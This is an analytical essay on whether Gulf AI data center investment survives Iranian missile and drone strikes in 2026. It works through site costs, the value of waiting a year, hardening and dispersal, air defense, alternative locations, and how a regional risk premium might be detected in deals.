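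Both statements can be true. At $12 million per megawatt, the rate for the $1.2 billion example site, 7 megawatts would cost $84 million. The actual cost is probably lower because part of the increase comes from a more efficient design. Pure DC's joint venture in Riyadh would cost about $690 million at the same rate, but the company has described only a plot and an initial design there, not construction. Permits and drawings are cheap and let a developer start quickly if the danger passes. Pure DC seems to have kept the right to build while holding back most of the money. It also conceded that the political environment "may have slowed sector investment". It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

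A week after the March strikes, the Canadian asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion AI partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority would go ahead as planned, according to Ma. Soliman (2026) cites the same confirmation in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. Neither names a site or says how much had been spent, and both wrote before the July strikes. A partnership like this usually commits money one project at a time, so Brookfield could keep the plan for years without building much.

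Khazna has shown more progress. In September it told Fattah and colleagues that it would deliver the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus in the fourth quarter. On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings for those 200 megawatts were complete. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026) describes the same news more cautiously, as the end of the main construction stages at two Khazna projects. The buildings still need working servers, and neither article shows that customers are using any. Khazna has therefore roughly kept its construction date, but there is no sign yet that the 200 megawatts have come online, which was also due to happen this year.

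At $12 million per megawatt, those two buildings account for about $2.4 billion. The campus's one-gigawatt first phase has a budget of $30 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). At the same rate, a gigawatt of buildings would cost $12 billion, so the budget presumably includes chips. If the owners have not yet installed the chips, they could still spend most of the $30 billion elsewhere.

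Amazon announced its Saudi cloud region in March 2024, with more than $5.3 billion of planned investment. On 31 August 2026, a month after the Bahrain strikes, it said the region was on track to open in December, but it did not say how much of the money it had spent. It also promised up to 50 megawatts in Humain's "AI Zone" by 2028. Before the war, Amazon (2025) and Humain had planned up to 150,000 AI chips for a site of that name in Riyadh. One of Nvidia's newest chips needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, so 50 megawatts would run about 25,000 of them, a sixth of the earlier figure. Amazon may have cut its plan, but the 50 megawatts could equally be a first stage, and Amazon's own chips may need less power.

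Microsoft's Saudi region is even older, announced in 2023 and fully built in 2024, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft to Launch Saudi Arabia East Cloud Region in November 2026*. In February, weeks before the war, Microsoft (2026) promised that customers could use it from the fourth quarter. In August the company narrowed that to November. On 28 November its public list of regions still marked the site "coming soon", according to a blog post by the software firm ifynx, *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), which notes that such lists often change only on opening day.

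Microsoft's later announcement is better evidence of its current view than the Saudi buildings, which it paid for long before anyone attacked a data center in the region. *Microsoft unveils huge spending expansion in Middle East* (Hale, 25 September 2026) reports new multi-billion-dollar spending in the Gulf states, which Microsoft committed to after the July strikes. The spending is still a promise, and Microsoft can slow it down.

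### What a year's delay is worth

A developer that waits gives up rent but keeps the construction money until it knows more about the risk. The $1.2 billion site from the earlier example earns $120 million a year after running costs. For simplicity, this example assumes that the developer pays cash, the site could open at once and would last indefinitely, and investors want an 8% annual return. If the site is safe, it is worth $120 million ÷ 0.08, or $1.5 billion, so building it creates $300 million of value.

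Now suppose that a year from now the developer will know whether Iran and the United States have made a lasting peace. With peace, the site is safe. Without it, the site has a 2.5% chance each year of a total loss that no insurance covers. If *I* is the yearly income, *r* the required return and *h* the yearly chance of loss, and the site earns nothing in the year it is lost or afterwards:

value of the site = *I* × (1 − *h*) ÷ (*r* + *h*)

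That gives $120 million × 0.975 ÷ 0.105, or $1.114 billion, which is $86 million less than the site costs. A developer who builds now gains $300 million if there is peace and loses $86 million if there isn't. A developer who waits a year builds only if there is peace, and the $300 million gained then is worth $278 million today.

| Chance of lasting peace | Build now | Wait a year | Wait, with a 30% chance of losing the tenant |
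|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $107 million | $139 million | $97 million |
| 80% | $223 million | $222 million | $156 million |
| 90% | $261 million | $250 million | $175 million |

At even odds, building now is profitable, but waiting a year is worth $32 million more. The developer would lose $120 million of rent but can earn 8%, or $96 million, by investing the $1.2 billion elsewhere. The net cost of waiting is therefore $24 million at the end of the year.

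The answer changes in the last column because a hyperscaler that needs capacity next year may sign with another landlord. If there is a 30% chance of that and no other tenant appears, the developer should build now even at 50-50 odds. The break-even chance of losing the tenant is about 23%. A developer whose signed tenant is in a hurry therefore has a good reason to go ahead, while one still looking for tenants usually doesn't.

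Waiting is also much better where the site is more exposed. With a 5% yearly chance of total loss, the site is worth only $877 million if the war goes on. If peace and continued war are equally likely, building now loses $12 million on average, and waiting is worth about $150 million more than building now. The developer would need to be about 94% sure of peace for building now to make sense. An American hyperscaler's site in Bahrain could well be this exposed.

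The calculation is different for a partly built site, because the developer can't get back what it has already spent. Suppose it has spent $1 billion of the $1.2 billion. Finishing costs another $200 million and produces a site worth $877 million even in the worse case, so the developer should finish. Waiting a year would lose $120 million of rent and gain only $16 million in return on the unspent $200 million. Khazna's two buildings and Microsoft's three sites are therefore weak evidence about new projects, since their owners would probably have completed them even if they thought the Gulf had become a bad place to start one.

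All of this assumes that the uncertainty will be resolved within the year. If it isn't, waiting only delays a $107 million gain, reducing its present value to $99 million. Investors who paused in March saw a ceasefire in April, an interim agreement in June and missiles on Bahrain in July, and by December there was still no settlement. Because a pause can turn into an unplanned withdrawal, an investor who waits should decide in advance what would end the wait, such as a signed agreement that survives six months or an insurer willing to sell a $500 million limit at 1%.

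### Hardening, dispersal and air defense

An investor can also build and pay for physical protection. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers add about 5% to 7% to the cost of a data center. For the $1.2 billion site, that is $60 million to $84 million. The company has an interest in making protection sound affordable, and its estimate doesn't specify which weapons the panels would stop. Panels that catch drone fragments may do very little against the cruise missiles that the IRGC said it used in July.

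At an 8% return, that money costs the owner $4.8 million to $6.7 million a year. If the site has a 2.5% yearly chance of total loss, the average loss is $30 million a year, so hardening pays for itself if it prevents about a fifth of that. With $3 billion of chips inside, the average loss rises to $105 million a year, and hardening needs to prevent only about 6% of it. However, most of that benefit goes to whoever owns the chips, while the developer pays for the hardening. The lease should split the cost between them, or the developer will probably build too little protection.

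Lower premiums add little to the case for hardening a site if the owner can buy only limited cover. If an insurer charged 10% less to cover a hardened site, an owner with full cover at April's 5% rate would save $6 million a year, roughly enough to pay for the walls. But an owner who can buy only a $100 million limit for $5 million would save $500,000.

Dispersal can lower the chance of a hit as well as the damage. The Abu Dhabi campus was originally planned for a single 10-square-mile site. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan, and four of them said it would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The original site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the campus. Moving later phases away from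 the base should help even if Iran keeps attacking the country.

G42 did not confirm these reports, telling Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Both accounts may be accurate, since the reported changes mostly concern later phases. Two people briefed on the plans expected the first phase to continue at its current site, with some added protection. That makes financial sense for a half-finished site, but it leaves the first gigawatt in what may be the most dangerous location.

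Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and building those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) says new underground data centers in the United States cost more than $2,000 per square foot. No one has published a price for the Gulf, and Reuters could not determine how much the revisions would add to the campus's cost or how long they would delay it.

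Air defense is the one kind of protection a private owner can't buy. Soliman describes two options, which a government could combine. It could place interceptors around each cluster of data centers, or protect them under a national shield along with hospitals and power grids. The first option concentrates protection where the investment is. The second may cost more, because defending a whole country is usually harder than defending a few points. Spreading data centers out makes the first option more expensive, since ten sites need more interceptor batteries than one campus.

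By Soliman's count, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones got through. He concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible at present". The share stopped is high, at about 93% of missiles and 95% of drones, but the risk to a site grows with each drone fired at it. If each of ten drones has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 drones it is 64%. A 95% rate therefore protects a site that Iran attacks occasionally much better than one it is determined to hit, and the Bahrain sites were attacked repeatedly in July.

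### Whether the Gulf's plans will survive

Ma and Soliman both expect state-backed projects to go ahead. Ma thinks the Gulf governments that own them see data centers as national infrastructure that they can't abandon just because the region has become more dangerous. The big sovereign funds of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE manage close to $6 trillion. Soliman adds that the Gulf still has cheap energy and a useful location. He puts the round-trip delay for data between the Gulf and users in South Asia at 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. He also says the Gulf state supplies the capital in many deals, so the hyperscaler risks much less of its own money.

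Events since July mostly support the narrow version of this prediction. Khazna finished its buildings, and Law360 found in September that the war had not stopped data center investment in the region. On 10 March, advisory firm DGA Group's *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers tested* (2026) also forecast that American-led investment would hold up over the long term, and so far it has not collapsed.

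The stronger version has held up less well. Soliman wrote in May that Iran's attempt to create hesitation "did not work", but Pure DC had already paused by then, and Reuters later reported that Emirati officials had begun reviewing their AI infrastructure plans soon after Iran's first attacks. Soliman had, however, recommended the same remedy, warning against putting gigawatts in "a single target-rich cluster". His comparisons also favor his case. He cites Taiwan, where decades of threats from Beijing did not drive out the chip industry, but nobody has bombed Taiwan's factories. Ukraine is a closer comparison, but the Western firms that expanded there sell weapons, which are in greater demand during a war.

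By September Ma was more worried about tenants than about Gulf governments. He told Fattah and colleagues that hyperscalers would most likely "hedge their global map", and that without their long-term commitments the largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". This is consistent with his April column, since a government can finish a building that nobody rents. Construction progress therefore can't show whether the projects will have tenants. Power use and signed leases would be better measures, but neither is public for the Abu Dhabi campus.

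So far the hyperscalers appear to be spreading their risk across the Gulf rather than leaving. Amazon is opening a region in Saudi Arabia while its regions in Bahrain and the UAE are still damaged, and it has said it remains committed to Bahrain. Microsoft announced more spending in several Gulf states at once. A company that spreads its computing this way can move customers if one country is attacked, although a wider war could reach every country it uses. The October attacks on Saudi airports showed that Saudi Arabia is also exposed, and Microsoft's new region there is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast near Bahrain.

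The case against building exposed sites starts with Iran's reasons for attacking them. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), Muhammad Saad argues that Iran came to see data centers as fair targets because Washington tied the Gulf's AI infrastructure to its own military operations, and that the April ceasefire did not change this. The July strikes support him, since an IRGC spokesperson described the target in Bahrain as "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". If he is right, an investor should be very reluctant to put new money into a site that will serve the American military within reach of Iran's missiles, even if it has thicker walls, because they would not remove Iran's motive for attacking it.

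But Iran may also want to hurt Gulf economies. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) presents the attacks, along with strikes on refineries and tourist attractions, as part of a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. If Iran mainly wants to hurt the American military, a data center in Riyadh that serves local hospitals is fairly safe. If it wants to hurt Gulf economies, a local bank's servers are a good target too, and an investor gains little protection by turning away American tenants. The known hits on Amazon sites fit both explanations, because Amazon is American and Gulf banks depend on it.

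I think the objection is strong against new American hyperscaler sites beside military bases and weak against smaller local ones. It would be stronger if investors had an equally good place to go.

### What the alternatives cost

Some investors are already looking elsewhere. A private equity manager told Semafor in March that interest in European data centers was even higher than expected. In June, Morgan Stanley analyst Mayank Maheshwari thought hyperscalers could divert projects to Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*. He did not name a project that had moved. Developers can also move within the region, and *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen* (Prabhu, 2026) describes one such plan in Oman.

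Gulf companies were already expanding abroad before the war, so their foreign projects are weak evidence that they are fleeing the Gulf. Semafor had previously reported that G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. Projects abroad can also fail for reasons other than war. A planned $1 billion data center in Kenya fell through in May, according to DW.

Electricity makes Europe an expensive substitute. The Next Web puts pre-war industrial power at about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour in Gulf markets and $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. A 100-megawatt site running at full load all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so powering it in those parts of Europe would cost $123 million to $254 million more a year than in the Gulf. Full war cover at 5% would cost $60 million for the building alone. Including the chips would raise that to $210 million, which is within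 the range of the extra power costs.

An owner can't buy that much cover, so a fairer comparison uses expected losses. At a 2.5% yearly chance of total loss, these are $105 million a year for the building and its chips, slightly less than the smallest saving on power. An investor comparing Abu Dhabi with an expensive European market could reasonably choose Abu Dhabi even after the strikes, if it could survive a total loss financially.

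The Gulf compares much less favorably with the United States. The Next Web reports that industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, so the Gulf probably has little or no cost advantage over American sites. Training an AI model doesn't require a data center near its users, so location gives an investor little reason to accept the war risk if the tenant mainly trains models. It is a better reason if the tenant serves people in Mumbai or Nairobi, which are much closer to the Gulf than to the United States.

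### Whether a risk premium shows up in deals

Witkoff said the Gulf carried a risk premium. If investors agree, they should pay less for data centers there. The example site, which earns $120 million a year, is worth $1.5 billion to buyers who require an 8% return and $1.33 billion, or 11% less, to buyers who require 9%. A few sales of similar sites before and after March would be enough for a rough estimate of the premium, but no sale of a Gulf data center since March seems to have a public price.

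The closest thing to evidence comes from a large private equity group, which told Fattah and colleagues that it was looking for Gulf data centers to buy now and sell later at higher prices. This could mean that prices have fallen and the group expects them to recover. But the group also said it expects demand to grow, so it might have been looking to buy even without a war.

Rents are no clearer, because most leases for whole buildings are private. Khazna reported no slowdown in customer demand, but a developer would rarely admit to one. Higher rents would also be hard to interpret, because landlords may be passing on the cost of insurance and walls rather than charging a risk premium. If tenants leave because of the danger, rents could fall even as investors' required returns rise.

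Advisers give mixed accounts of deal activity. Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks told Tom's Hardware that "the volumes of work are only up". Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said decisions were taking longer. Jacopo Pichelli, who advises regional operators at FTI Capital Advisors, said local investors were undeterred, while some international investors were carrying on almost as before and others were waiting. These accounts are consistent if local investors have replaced some of the cautious foreign ones. The number of projects could then stay the same even though foreign investors want a much higher return.

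Many of the deals are also only announcements. The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT, lists a $1.2 billion pledge by Al Moammar Information Systems to expand its data centers to 192 megawatts and an $800 million pledge by NHC Innovation for a site that could reach 65 megawatts by 2033. On 7 December MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reported a framework agreement for another campus. Counting these alongside Khazna's finished buildings would overstate data center activity in the Gulf. A better count would include only projects that have started construction since March and record how many others missed their start dates.

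Even good data on prices would mix the war with other changes.

| Other cause | How it could mislead | A comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export rules | Washington eased them for some UAE buyers in 2026, which may have raised values while the war lowered them | AI sites in the UAE against ordinary cloud sites there |
| Energy costs | The war raised fuel prices worldwide, so sites elsewhere may have lost value too | Gulf sites against sites in Asia, after subtracting power costs |
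| OpenAI's retreat from overseas sites | Weaker demand from one tenant can look like fear of missiles | Sites that depend on OpenAI against sites that don't |
| State money | A sovereign fund may pay more than a private buyer would | Sales between private companies only |

Fattah and colleagues report that the first phase of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi campus has stopped using the Stargate name, but this is very weak evidence of a risk premium from the war. OpenAI has also dropped the name from newer projects and pulled back from other international Stargate sites. It paused its British project over the price of electricity, and it says it is making good progress in the UAE.

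Power supply could also slow the Abu Dhabi campus, regardless of the war. At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the later phases come late, the grid may be as responsible for the delay as the war. The strain on the grid also gives the UAE a second reason to spread the buildings out.

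Comparing changes across regions would remove some of this. Suppose the return that buyers require rises from 8% to 9.5% for Gulf data centers between February and December, and from 8% to 8.6% for similar sites in Malaysia and India. The 0.6-point rise in Asia probably reflects interest rates, energy and the general mood about AI. The remaining 0.9 points are a first estimate of the Gulf's added risk premium. That estimate would still include the effect of easier chip rules in the UAE, which lower the required return, so the true premium there could be higher.

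The July strikes offer a second check. Washington's rules and OpenAI's plans did not change the week missiles hit Zallaq and Askar, so a jump in required returns right after those strikes would most likely come from the war. An investor with access to private bids could look for such a jump. The most useful evidence would be two bids from the same buyer for sites with equal rent and lease length, one in Bahrain with an American tenant and one in western Saudi Arabia with a local tenant.
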